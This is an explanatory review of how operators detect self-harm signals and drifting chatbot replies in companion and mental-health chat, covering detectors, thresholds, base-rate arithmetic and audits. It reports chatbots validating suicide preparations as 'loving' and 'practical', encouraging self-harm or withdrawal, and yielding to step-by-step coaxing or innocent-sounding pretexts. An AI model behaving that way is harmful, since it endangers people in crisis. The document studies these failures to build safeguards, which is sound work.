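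Time gaps would be useful in a companion app, since two messages can mean something different a minute apart and two weeks apart. But the results are weak, with a macro F1 of 0.35 over four risk levels on the original data. It rose to 0.51 after the team added reworded copies of the rarest examples and 3,722 further sequences labelled by language models. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the added data also changed the test set and reworded copies of one sequence may have ended up in both training and test sets. Predicting the risk in a person's next post is also harder than detection, because that post may have little to do with the last five.

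This design has a weakness in cases like the woman's. The encoder encodes "Saturday, probably. My sister's away then" by itself, so the message's vector represents little more than a day and an absent sister. The second network has to connect that vector with the one for not wanting to wake up, and it can do so only if its training data contain enough plans that emerge this way.

### Keeping a running score

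A running score needs even less storage, because the detector keeps only one number per conversation. One version comes from industrial quality control, where engineers use it to notice slow faults:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + r_t − 0.2)

Here r_t is the risk score of message t, and S_t is the running score after it. Subtracting 0.2 each time allows for an ordinary level of gloom, and the maximum keeps the score from falling below zero, so a cheerful hour can't build up credit against later distress. The message scores in this example are invented for illustration:

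| Turn | Message risk | Risk minus 0.2 | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

With an alarm level of 0.6, no single message would trigger an alarm, but the running score passes that level at turn six. The six scores average only 0.33, so averaging would miss the rise.

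The running score measures how much distress has built up, not whether it is getting worse. If the same six messages came in the opposite order, from 0.50 down to 0.10, the score would pass 0.6 at turn three even though the person was calming down. The result also depends heavily on the allowance of 0.2. If every message scores 0.25, the running score rises by 0.05 per turn and sets off the alarm at turn 13 without any change in the person's mood. An operator could set the allowance from each user's usual level, but then constant despair would be treated as normal.

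Adding up scores also doesn't recover meaning the message scores missed. The woman's message about not waking up scored 0.71, which raised the running score from 0 to 0.51. Her message about Saturday scored only 0.03, so the running score fell to 0.34 just as she revealed what may be a plan. A running score works better if each message score comes from a detector that also takes the earlier turns as input.

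CRA-Net, from *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, computes a running risk score from three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the chatbot is refusing less often than before. A weighted sum of these signals had an AUROC of only about 0.60, so CRA-Net uses a small trained network to combine them.

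The designers trained and tested CRA-Net on synthetic sessions of eight user turns, each paired with a harmless session of the same length on the same topic. Matching the lengths is sensible because in an older collection every attack has three user turns and every harmless chat has one, so a program that only counted turns would get a perfect score. CRA-Net also reached an AUROC of 0.919 on 972 conversations that included attacks written by people. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 reached 0.695 on the same conversations, but Qwen3Guard, an even smaller general guard model that reads the whole conversation, reached 0.997. The attacks and the harmless chats came from different collections, so differences in style may have helped all three models.

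CRA-Net is designed to catch people who coax forbidden information out of a chatbot step by step, and nobody has shown that it detects self-harm. Distance from the opening topic is a poor sign of risk in a companion chat, because the conversation may wander from work to dinner to a friend's wedding. A chatbot that gradually stops refusing is more relevant, because the user might be suicidal.

### Drift in the chatbot's replies

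A user's state and a chatbot's replies can get worse independently. MindGuard and valence trends follow the user, but a detector has to read the replies to notice that a chatbot has begun to agree that the user is a burden. Each kind of drift can also make the other worse, since Chu and colleagues found that companions mirror their users' emotions. A single score for the whole conversation would not show which side had changed, and the operator needs to know that to decide whether to offer the user help, correct the chatbot, or both.

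Liao, Lim and colleagues ran simulated conversations with commercial chatbots. In one, the simulated user described preparations for suicide over three consecutive turns, and the chatbot called them "loving" and "practical". It gave no crisis resources in any of the conversation's 20 turns. In another, the simulated user had disclosed warning signs by turn 8, but the app's content filter didn't activate until turn 18, and the planning resumed at turn 19.

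*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how failure rates vary with conversation length. The researchers wrote 1,300 settings, each with a user, a companion character and a situation designed to provoke one of 13 kinds of harm. One language model played the user and ten others each played the companion, in separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. The share of conversations with an unsafe reply rose from 9.80% at one turn to 19.71% at three, 25.08% at five and 28.14% at seven. The models differed widely at seven turns, with GPT-5.6 Luna failing in 5.39% of conversations and Qwen3-32B in 57.91%.

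Of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, 83.58% did so after the first reply, so a test of single replies would miss them. However, an even spread would put 86% of the failures after the first reply, since six of the seven replies come then. The first unsafe reply came at turn 2 or 3 in about 40% of these conversations and at turn 6 or 7 in only 16%. The rise from 9.80% to 28.14% therefore seems to reflect more opportunities to fail rather than steadily more dangerous replies. That still matters to a user who talks for hours, and is one argument for limiting session length. The figures cover all 13 kinds of harm, including manipulation and a companion's infidelity, and the model playing the user had instructions to apply pressure.

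Other studies give better evidence that the replies themselves get worse. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) scored every turn in simulated chats with vulnerable users, and the average score for concerning behaviour rose as the chats went on. The conversations followed four patterns: some stayed at low risk, some escalated gradually, some escalated just after the first turn and stayed at the higher level, and some escalated and then recovered. A detector that looks only for a steady rise would miss the early escalations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes a 40-turn test that OpenAI published in October 2025. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the number of earlier messages grew, while the October version was more stable, so training can reduce this decline.

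The CompanionSafe team used its failures to train a guard model, CompanionGuard, which reads the conversation and classifies the chatbot's latest reply. Suppose a chatbot replies sensibly three times and then writes that nobody else will ever understand the user. The team makes two training examples from this conversation, labelling the part up to the third reply "safe" and the part up to the fourth "unsafe", along with the kind of harm, and discards the rest. The examples differ by only one exchange, so the guard has to learn what changed. If the team had instead labelled the whole conversation unsafe, the guard could have learned to treat the harmless opening, or the topic itself, as a warning sign.

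On 857 held-out examples, CompanionGuard had an F1 of 0.77 for detecting unsafe replies. That is barely better than flagging every example, which would have had an F1 of 0.76 because 62% of the examples were unsafe. Accuracy shows a clearer improvement, at 74% compared with 62% for flagging everything. It was also much better than the other models at naming the kind of harm. On a separate set of real companion conversations, its F1 was 0.59, against 0.30 for the Llama Guard model it was based on.

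All of CompanionGuard's training examples come from conversations that eventually failed. None come from long conversations that stay safe, so it may raise more false alarms in ordinary use. A language model assigned the labels, and in a check it agreed closely with people (kappa of 0.95).

SHIELD, presented in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025), is a simpler supervisor for the chatbot's replies. It is an ordinary language model instructed to read the user's message and the companion's reply, then either let the reply pass or write a warning. It checks for five problems, including emotional over-attachment, manipulation and encouragement to withdraw from other people. Self-harm is not one of them, because SHIELD is meant to act before a crisis.

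In 498 conversations with five chatbots, SHIELD caught 38 of the 64 inappropriate replies (59%) and wrongly flagged 22 of the 433 appropriate ones (5%). With more detailed instructions, it caught more problems but raised more false alarms. When the team used Llama Guard 4 as the supervisor, it caught nothing. Ben-Zion and colleagues want to catch patterns that can take weeks or months to develop, but each test conversation was a single message and reply, which they acknowledge is a serious limitation.

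GAUGE uses the probabilities a chatbot assigns to each possible next word to estimate how a reply shifts the emotional state of the conversation, so it needs no separate model to read the text. It is meant to detect escalation in which no reply is toxic but the chatbot keeps reinforcing the user's distress. Because it runs while the chatbot is writing, it could in principle allow intervention before the user sees the reply. However, the operator needs access to the chatbot's probabilities, which it may not have if it rents a model from another company. A shift in mood is not a self-harm signal, for the same reason that a low valence score isn't.

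### Reviewing the whole transcript

A detector that runs after a conversation ends can use all of it, including later messages that explain earlier ones. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, 2026) describes ASTRA, which gives the full transcript to GPT-5 with instructions written by three clinicians. ASTRA returns four yes-or-no labels for the user, including thoughts of self-harm, and four for the AI therapist, including a poor response to such thoughts. The separate labels distinguish drift in the user from drift in the AI.

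Clinicians wrote 100 conversations for the test, about half with 15 to 30 turns and half with 31 to 60. They were asked to make half of the risks subtle, such as a user describing life as pointless. ASTRA identified every conversation in which the user showed signs of self-harm, with no false alarms. But only about 21 conversations showed these signs, so the true recall could be as low as 84%. The clinicians also wrote the conversations to display the eight categories, and real ones may be less clear.

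ASTRA was worse at judging the therapist. It caught only 74% of the poor responses to self-harm, missing about 6 of 23. These may be harder to detect than a user's statements, which appear in the transcript, because a poor response often leaves something out.

| System | What it reads | What it returns | Whose drift it can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard | User's message and earlier turns | One of three categories | User's |
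| CRA-Net | The session so far | A running risk score | Both, in one score |
| CompanionGuard | Chatbot's reply and earlier turns | Safe, or one of 13 harms | Chatbot's |
| SHIELD | User's message and chatbot's reply | No action, or a warning | Chatbot's |
| GAUGE | Chatbot's word probabilities | The shift in emotional state | Chatbot's |
| ASTRA | The finished transcript | Eight yes-or-no labels | Both, with separate labels |

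ASTRA's labels come too late to trigger a banner during the conversation, and they don't show when the risk began. An operator could still use them to find conversations that its faster detector missed, or to decide whether to check on someone the next time they open the app.

### Across weeks of separate chats

People return to companions for months. For *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) recruited people who had used a general chatbot for at least six months. The 22 participants whose histories they used had a median of 364 chats. Morrin notes that harmful spirals often last hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, while multi-turn tests tend to use about five turns.

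As of early December 2026, no published test shows a system detecting a slow decline over weeks of separate chats with real users. MindGuard assesses each conversation separately, and Farinhas and colleagues list detection across sessions as future work. CRA-Net, SHIELD and ASTRA have been tested only within single conversations. Carrying a running score from one chat to the next would not solve the problem. In the illustration, five messages that score 0.03 reduce a score of 0.85 to zero, so a few minutes of small talk would erase it. With a much smaller allowance, the score would last for weeks, but it would also keep rising for anyone who often complains.

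ChatGPT comes closest. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a specially trained model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, when a chat contains signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use these notes in later chats if they become relevant, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time. ChatGPT could therefore use a summary to connect the woman's message about not waking up with one about Saturday in a later chat.

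In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% across separate chats and by 50% within long ones. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests used conversations built to resemble high-risk situations and measured ChatGPT's replies. They didn't measure how often the system wrote a summary when it should have. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an error in one could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later chats. This method also depends on an early chat containing something serious enough to write down, which may never happen if someone gets slightly worse each week.

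Giving a chatbot memory isn't enough either. Min and colleagues used the donated histories to simulate users who talked to an assistant with memory over 60 sessions, with a suicidal, self-harm or anxiety crisis halfway through. After the crisis, the assistant's advice fitted the user's readiness less well than in matched conversations without a crisis, mostly because it recommended next steps too early. It also often failed to follow up on the crisis or help plan what to do next. The crisis came from an explicit script, so the study doesn't test whether the assistant would detect one that developed gradually.

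A proper test would need months of real conversations, shared with consent, and information about what happened to the people who wrote them. Morrin proposes that clinicians collect donated transcripts and link them to health records, including admissions and self-harm. Transcripts alone aren't enough, because two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind.

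## Thresholds when the signal is rare

Very few messages to a chatbot contain a self-harm signal, so even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages, or 1 in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

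ChatGPT had over 1 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. If the share is still 0.15%, that is about 1.5 million people a week. OpenAI's later posts, such as *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), give no newer percentages.

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, because small differences in measurement matter a great deal for events this rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless messages would produce an estimate of 0.05% even if nobody had mentioned suicide. OpenAI gives no precision or recall for the system behind the estimates, so outsiders can't correct for these errors. It says that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. If 10,000 people took a test that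 is right 99% of the time, it would flag the one sick person and about 100 healthy ones.

Signals are more common where people come to talk about their problems. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, and the clinicians confirmed a self-harm signal in 6 (1.0%). With so few cases, the true share could be from 0.4% to 2.2%. This is a share of conversations, not messages, and covers only users who agreed to share their data for research. Neither source covers an app sold as a companion, such as Replika.

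### From base rate to precision

Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Out of N messages, bN contain a real signal, and the detector flags rbN of them. It also flags f(1 − b)N of the harmless ones. Precision is the first number of flags divided by all the flags, and N cancels out:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The larger MindGuard model had a false positive rate of 3.1% at 90% recall. Applied to one million messages with OpenAI's base rate of 0.05%, those rates give:

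| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real signal | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Harmless | 30,985 | 968,515 | 999,500 |
| Total | 31,435 | 968,565 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 450 out of 31,435, or 1.4%, so about 69 flags are wrong for each one that is right.

This is an illustration, not a forecast for either product, because the rates come from different populations. The base rate covers everything people ask ChatGPT, including recipes and code. MindGuard's rates come from 67 chats in which psychologists played patients, and they include threats to other people as well as self-harm. A detector might raise fewer false alarms on recipes than on talk about depression.

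Precision depends on the base rate as much as on the detector. On MindGuard's own test, where 3.7% of turns were unsafe, its precision at the same threshold was about 53%. The next table keeps recall at 90% and varies the other two rates.

| False positive rate | Precision at a base rate of 0.05% | At 1% | At 3.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 1.4% | 23% | 53% |
| 1% | 4.3% | 48% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 31% | 90% | 97% |
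| 0.045% | 50% | 95% | 99% |

For half of its flags to be correct at OpenAI's base rate, the detector can flag at most 0.045% of harmless messages, or about 1 in 2,200. MindGuard flags harmless messages at 69 times that rate.

Few tests are large enough to show that a detector's false positive rate is as low as 0.045%. MindGuard's test has about 1,090 safe turns, so a detector with that rate would raise about half a false alarm on average. If a detector makes no mistakes on n harmless messages, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show a rate of 0.045% or lower, a developer would therefore need about 6,700 harmless messages without a false alarm. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), which describes a guardrail for other kinds of content, reports one false alarm on 238 harmless prompts, or 0.42%, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be above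 2%.

Raising the threshold lowers both the false positive rate and recall. The trade-off between them also varies widely across ready-made tools. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested three of these tools on medical questions. Llama Guard blocked over 98% of the harmful questions and 6.4% of the harmless ones, whereas OpenAI's moderation tool blocked only 46% of the harmful ones and almost none of the harmless ones. Google's ShieldGemma also blocked over 98% of the harmful questions, but only 1.3% of the harmless ones, so a tool that suits the material can reduce false positives without lowering recall.

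### Errors over a whole conversation

A detector that scores every message has many chances to be wrong about the same person. The chats in MindGuard's test averaged about 17 user messages. If each harmless message has a 3.1% chance of a false flag, and the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless chat of that length contains at least one is:

1 − 0.969¹⁷ = 0.41

After 50 messages the chance is 79%.

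A detector's errors on the same user's messages aren't independent. Someone who writes "this job is killing me" will probably write something similar again, and a detector that misreads it once is likely to misread it twice. If the detector also reads earlier turns, whatever misled it stays in its input. False alarms may therefore be concentrated among certain users, such as someone who spends an evening plotting a crime novel.

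Clustering changes how many harmless chats contain false flags, but not the average number per harmless chat, which is 17 × 0.031, or 0.53. If false flags come in groups of three, about 18% of harmless chats contain at least one. If the detector flags either every message in a chat or none, only 3.1% do. Clustering therefore means that fewer users get false flags, but those who do get them repeatedly.

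Missed signals also cluster by person. Someone who always speaks in hints may never set off the detector, however many messages they send. If misses were independent and each had a probability of 10%, the detector would miss all three of a person's messages with real signals only once in 1,000 times.

People use companions for months, so even very low error rates become noticeable. A person who sends 30 messages a day sends almost 11,000 a year and, at the false positive rate of 0.045%, would get about five false flags.

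An operator that acts at most once per conversation should measure its detector per conversation too. Both the base rate and the false positive rate change when the unit is a conversation instead of a turn. In MindGuard's test, 3.7% of turns were unsafe, but 25.4% of conversations contained at least one unsafe turn.

### What a score means

To choose a threshold sensibly, an operator needs calibrated scores, and a score is calibrated only for the base rate of the data used to calibrate it. The correction for a new base rate is easiest with odds, which are p / (1 − p):

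corrected odds = original odds × (odds of a signal in live traffic / odds of a signal in the calibration data)

In the invented example, the message about not waking up scored 0.71, which is odds of 2.45 to 1. Suppose the developer calibrated the detector on data in which half the messages were real signals, so the odds of a real signal were 1 to 1. If only 0.05% of messages in live traffic are real signals, the odds there are 1 to 1,999. The corrected odds for this message are then 2.45 to 1,999, a probability of about 1 in 800. For a flag to be right half the time, the score would have to be 0.9995.

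The figure of one in 800 describes all messages that score 0.71, most of which would be harmless ones the detector has misread. It sounds absurd for her message about not wanting to wake up because a person could tell that message apart from the others at a glance. This is a good reason to have something more capable than the detector review the flagged messages.

The formula also assumes that signals look the same in both sets of data, and that harmless messages do too. The second assumption fails if the harmless examples came from forums about video games. A safer method is to sample live messages from each range of scores, have people label them, and count the real signals in each range. Recalibrating lets the operator estimate how many false alarms a threshold will cause, but it doesn't make the detector better at telling signals from harmless messages.

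Guard models write a verdict, but Farinhas and colleagues obtained a score from the probability that the model assigned to the word "unsafe" at the point where it gives its verdict. An operator that uses only the verdict accepts whatever balance between missed harm and false alarms the model's training produced. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that guard models tend to be overconfident, mostly towards "safe". On one set of prompts, Llama Guard 3 missed 50% of the harmful ones and flagged 5% of the harmless ones.

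In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. This works if the missed content scores higher than most harmless content. But if a message such as "Saturday, probably. My sister's away then" scores 0.03, any threshold low enough to catch it would also flag more harmless messages than an operator could tolerate.

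### Weighing the two kinds of error

A missed signal and a false alarm are rarely equally bad. Let B be the good that an action does when the signal is real, and C the harm it does when the message is harmless. If p is the calibrated probability of a real signal, acting is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose an operator judges that showing a helpline banner to one person at risk is worth 200 needless banners. The threshold for showing it is then a probability of risk of 1/201, or about 0.5%. If the same operator thinks one justified call to a parent is worth only four needless calls, the threshold for calling is 1/5, or 20%. People will disagree about these ratios, but any choice of threshold implies one, even if nobody writes it down.

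Average precision is a poor guide to whether to lower a threshold further. At 95% recall, MindGuard's false positive rate rises from 3.1% to 5.4%. In the million messages, this catches 25 more signals and adds about 23,000 false alarms, or 920 for each extra signal. An operator that accepts 69 false alarms per real signal might well refuse that trade. (The 920 is very rough, because in MindGuard's test the step from 90% to 95% recall amounts to about two messages.)

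### Two-stage detection

For one million messages, checking 31,435 flags at two minutes each would take a person over 1,000 hours. A two-stage design like Ash's reduces this work. A small encoder with a low threshold screens every message, and a larger model checks only the messages it flags. The operator can add a human reviewer after that.

This example uses MindGuard's rates for the encoder and invented rates for the later stages. The larger model keeps 95% of the real signals and 2% of the false alarms, and the reviewer keeps 95% of the real signals and 10% of the false alarms.

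| After this stage | Real signals left | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 450 | 30,985 | 1.4% |
| Larger model | 428 | 620 | 41% |
| Human reviewer | 406 | 62 | 87% |

The larger model processes only about 3% of the messages, so it can cost 30 times as much per message as the encoder without costing more in total. The reviewer's work falls from over 1,000 hours to about 35.

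Recall falls at every stage, here from 90% to 81%. The false alarms that reach the second stage resemble real signals, so a model that flags 2% of ordinary messages will probably flag more than 2% of these. It helps to give the larger model text the encoder didn't have, such as the rest of the conversation.

A confirmed flag also raises the base rate for the messages that follow. If 10% of those messages contain a signal, a detector with MindGuard's rates has a precision of 76% on them. The operator can then lower the threshold for the rest of the conversation or send every new message straight to the larger model. In the invented example, the larger model could then read the message about Saturday, which the encoder would not have passed on.

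Human reviewers are the scarcest resource in the design. When Stamatis and colleagues audited Ash, a language model judged each finished conversation four times. For 10,000 conversations from September 2025, clinicians read every one that the model had flagged at least once and Ash's live classifier hadn't flagged. They confirmed a signal in 45 of these 276 conversations (16%). The clinicians couldn't keep up with that much reading, so for 10,000 conversations from December the team required at least three flags out of four. That left 68 conversations to read, and the clinicians confirmed a signal in 35 (51%).

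The higher threshold doesn't seem to have missed much. None of the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags involved someone who disclosed a self-harm signal and got no crisis resources. On the random sample of 600, the stricter judge flagged all 6 real cases and 5 harmless ones, a precision of 55% at a base rate of 1%. At ChatGPT's base rate for messages, the same error rates would give a precision of less than 6%.

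OpenAI also seems to be short of reviewers. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the few people who review ChatGPT messages can't keep up with the millions they have to go through. If flags arrive faster than people can read them, a real signal can sit unread even though the detector caught it. A higher threshold may then get help to more people by producing fewer flags.

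### Matching the threshold to the action

One threshold can't suit every action, because the harm of a false alarm depends on what the operator does with the flag. A discreet banner irritates the user only briefly, and they can ignore it. The classifier behind Anthropic's banner flags fiction about suicide as well as possible ideation, which would be a serious flaw in a system that alerted relatives but matters little for a banner. But at a false positive rate of 3.1%, an ordinary user would see about one needless banner every two chats, and might stop noticing them by the time one was justified.

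The threshold for blocking a reply should be higher than the threshold for adding a banner, because losing a good reply may harm someone in distress. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* found that a guardrail that blocks a question also prevents the chatbot from giving a careful refusal that fits the situation.

A call to a parent reveals something private, and the operator can't take it back. If the operator called parents based on the encoder's flags alone, it would alarm 69 families for each one with a child at risk. An action like this needs later stages, a much higher threshold, or both.

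Trusted Contact, a ChatGPT feature, lets adults name someone for OpenAI to notify. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that an automated flag is enough for ChatGPT to tell the user that it may notify the contact and to suggest how to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then read the case, and OpenAI notifies the contact only if they also see a serious concern. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour and admits that a notice may not reflect exactly what the person is going through. The notice contains no chat details, which makes a mistaken one less harmful and so justifies a somewhat lower threshold. A banner has to appear in less than an hour, and it can because it doesn't need a reviewer.

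Meta is more willing to risk false alarms. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), staff review every flagged chat before alerting a parent, but they send the alert even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous, accepting that some alerts will be needless. This policy fits the formula if B, the good an alert can do a child in danger, is very large. It is harder to defend for a teenager whose distress is about the parent, because C is then large too.

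The alerts in ChatGPT's version for teenagers may have the opposite problem. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, set up more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. None of the parent accounts received an alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts, which suggested to the testers that the system responds more to accumulated history than to the seriousness of a message.

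OpenAI disputes the test, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. Its spokesperson said that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so most of the tests may have ended before the alerts were working. Common Sense Media answered that it had linked some of the accounts long enough beforehand and that none of them got a prompt alert. If an account's history does count for that much, it probably raises precision, since a signal is more likely to be real in an account that has shown others. But the system could then miss a teenager who says something explicit in a first conversation, when there is no history to use.

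## Missed signals and false alarms in real conversations

Test accounts show how a system reacts to what testers choose to type. Two studies from 2026 looked at real users' messages to chatbots, and both found signals that are hard to reproduce in a test.

### The Ash audit

Stamatis and colleagues audited Ash, whose live classifier works separately from the conversational model that writes the replies. They randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share data for research. A language-model judge assessed each conversation four times. Two psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but the live classifier had not, and a third settled disagreements.

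| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flags needed from the judge's four runs | 1 | 3 |
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Live classifier had flagged too | 300 | 156 |
| Psychologists read | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed a signal | 45 | 35 |
| Ash gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The live classifier missed all 80 confirmed conversations. In 77 of them, the conversational model still pointed the user to a crisis line. The other three were about self-injury, not suicide. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, the user agreed to contact someone, but Ash gave no helpline. In the third, Ash calmed the user without mentioning a helpline, and the user later left feedback saying the urge to self-harm had gone.

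Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. The rate was higher among conversations with real signals, because the psychologists found no signal in 264 of the 800.

The study doesn't report the live classifier's recall, but its counts allow a rough estimate. The judge and the classifier both flagged 456 conversations, which the psychologists didn't review. If all 456 contained a real signal, the classifier caught 456 and missed 80, a recall of 85%. The random sample of 600 conversations suggests a lower figure, because 1% of them contained signals, which implies about 200 in the full 20,000. Missing 80 of those would put recall at 60%, though this estimate rests on only six confirmed cases. Even so, the classifier probably missed at least one signal in seven, and the conversational model made up for nearly all of these misses.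 The classifier's precision is unknown because the audit only checked conversations it had not flagged.

In the random sample, all six users with a confirmed signal received crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that Ash fails to provide these resources in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But if only 1% of conversations contain a signal, a 0.5% failure rate would mean that half of the users who need the resources don't receive them. The six successes make that unlikely, but six cases are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 46% among these users.

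Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the company partly funded a fifth author. The reviewers of the random sample didn't know the judge's or the classifier's results, which reduces the risk of bias. Outsiders can't repeat the review because the transcripts are private.

The team also ran four simulated tests with the classifier and banner switched off, so they measured only the conversational model's replies and could not have revealed the classifier's 80 misses. In two of the tests, Ash and the general-purpose models all scored close to 100%. In a third, Ash gave a harmful reply to 0.4% of prompts about suicide and self-harm, rising to 10% when the tester followed up with an innocent-sounding reason for asking.

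### Suicidal messages in chat logs

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

A language model scored each message from 0 to 10 on 28 codes, such as whether a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and could use the three previous messages as context. For suicidal thoughts, the team counted only scores of 9 or 10. Two researchers read all 81 messages that met this threshold and confirmed 69, a precision of 85%. For thoughts of violence against others, they confirmed 82 of 133 (62%).

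The 69 messages are probably an undercount. The code covers explicit statements of a present or future wish to die or self-harm, and excludes song lyrics, metaphors, past intentions and talk about other people. These rules reduce false alarms, but they can miss someone who pastes in a sad song because it fits how they feel. The high threshold also favours precision over recall. The team checked recall on only ten randomly chosen messages, far too few to find signals this rare.

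Even in this group, explicit messages were rare, at about 1 in 5,700 messages, counting the chatbots' replies. They were also concentrated among a few people, with only three of the 19 users sending five or more.

Moore and colleagues estimate that chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help soon after 56% of these messages, and encouraged or enabled self-harm after about 10%. The 10% figure may be too high. The language model classified the replies, and when people checked ten that it had flagged as encouraging self-harm, they agreed with it on only three.

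### How accuracy hides the worst cases

A model can have the best overall accuracy and still miss the people at highest risk. *MHDash* (Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to turn 1,000 social media posts into simulated ten-round chats between a user and a supporter. Psychology experts had rated the posts for risk level and type of concern. The team trained two encoders on 700 of the chats, then tested them and six language models on 150 others. The language models received instructions and five examples.

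| Model | Accuracy on risk level | Recall, severe risk | Recall, moderate risk | Recall, suicide attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 68% | 0% | 91% | 0% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 68% | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 100% | 48% | 50% |

The test set had only eight severe cases, so missing all of them lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points. A model that labeled every chat as unrelated to suicide would have been right 57% of the time.

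With a recall of 0%, the encoders never labelled a severe case as severe, but they didn't necessarily label those cases as harmless. RoBERTa ranked chats by risk better than the other seven models, so it may have labelled many severe cases as moderate. A detector that flags both levels would still have caught those. The mistake matters when the operator responds differently to each level, for instance by alerting a relative only in severe cases.

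The language models' perfect recall for severe risk overstates how well they judge risk. GPT-4o put only 40 of the 150 chats at the right risk level. Of those 40, 19 were severe or moderate cases, so it correctly labelled at most 21 of the roughly 85 chats unrelated to suicide. Some of its errors would be harmless, such as choosing "no risk" instead of "not related". But Zhang and colleagues don't report false positive rates, so GPT-4o may have caught every severe case partly by overrating risk in general.

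The experts rated the original posts, not the chats GPT-4o wrote from them. GPT-4o was sometimes told to write a chat about recovery, which may no longer carry the risk of the original post. Recovery chats were among those the models classified worst.

### Where the definitions disagree

For some messages, researchers disagree on whether a flag would be correct. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,003 prompts with indirect expressions of distress, suicide and self-harm, mostly from Singaporean sources, and developed its own labels. The table compares these labels with the instructions for Ash's judge and the codes for the chat logs.

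| Message | Ash's judge | Chat-log codes | Singapore labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This job is killing me" | No flag | Not counted | Benign |
| "Nothing will ever get better" | No flag | Not counted | Distress |
| "I wish I could sleep and not wake up" | Flag if there are other warning signs | Unclear | Suicidal, lowest of five levels |
| "I tried to end my life once, years ago" | No flag without current signs | Not counted | Suicidal, highest of five levels |

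Passive ideation causes disagreement even when people express it plainly. Moore and colleagues give "I don't want to be here anymore. I feel too sad" as an example of suicidal thoughts. The instructions for Ash's judge list almost the same words, without "I feel too sad", as an example of distress about a situation. The judge would probably not flag the woman's message about not waking up unless she also showed another warning sign. A detector built to one of these definitions would appear to make many errors when tested against another.

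In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), the commercial chatbots gave a referral in every simulated conversation that opened with a plain statement of passive ideation, active ideation or intent. Sometimes the referral came only after the user had made more than one such statement.

Mentions of past attempts cause the widest disagreement because past attempts are among the best predictors of future risk, yet someone who mentions one from ten years ago may be safe now.

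### Indirect and coded language

People may hint at suicidal thoughts because they find them hard to say, or change their wording to avoid a response they don't want. In one Ash conversation, a user described a private code in which symbols stood for self-harm and colours for levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier missed it, but the conversational model interpreted the code and offered crisis resources. Training on familiar wording can't teach a classifier a code that one person has invented, but a conversational model can interpret the code if the explanation is in its input.

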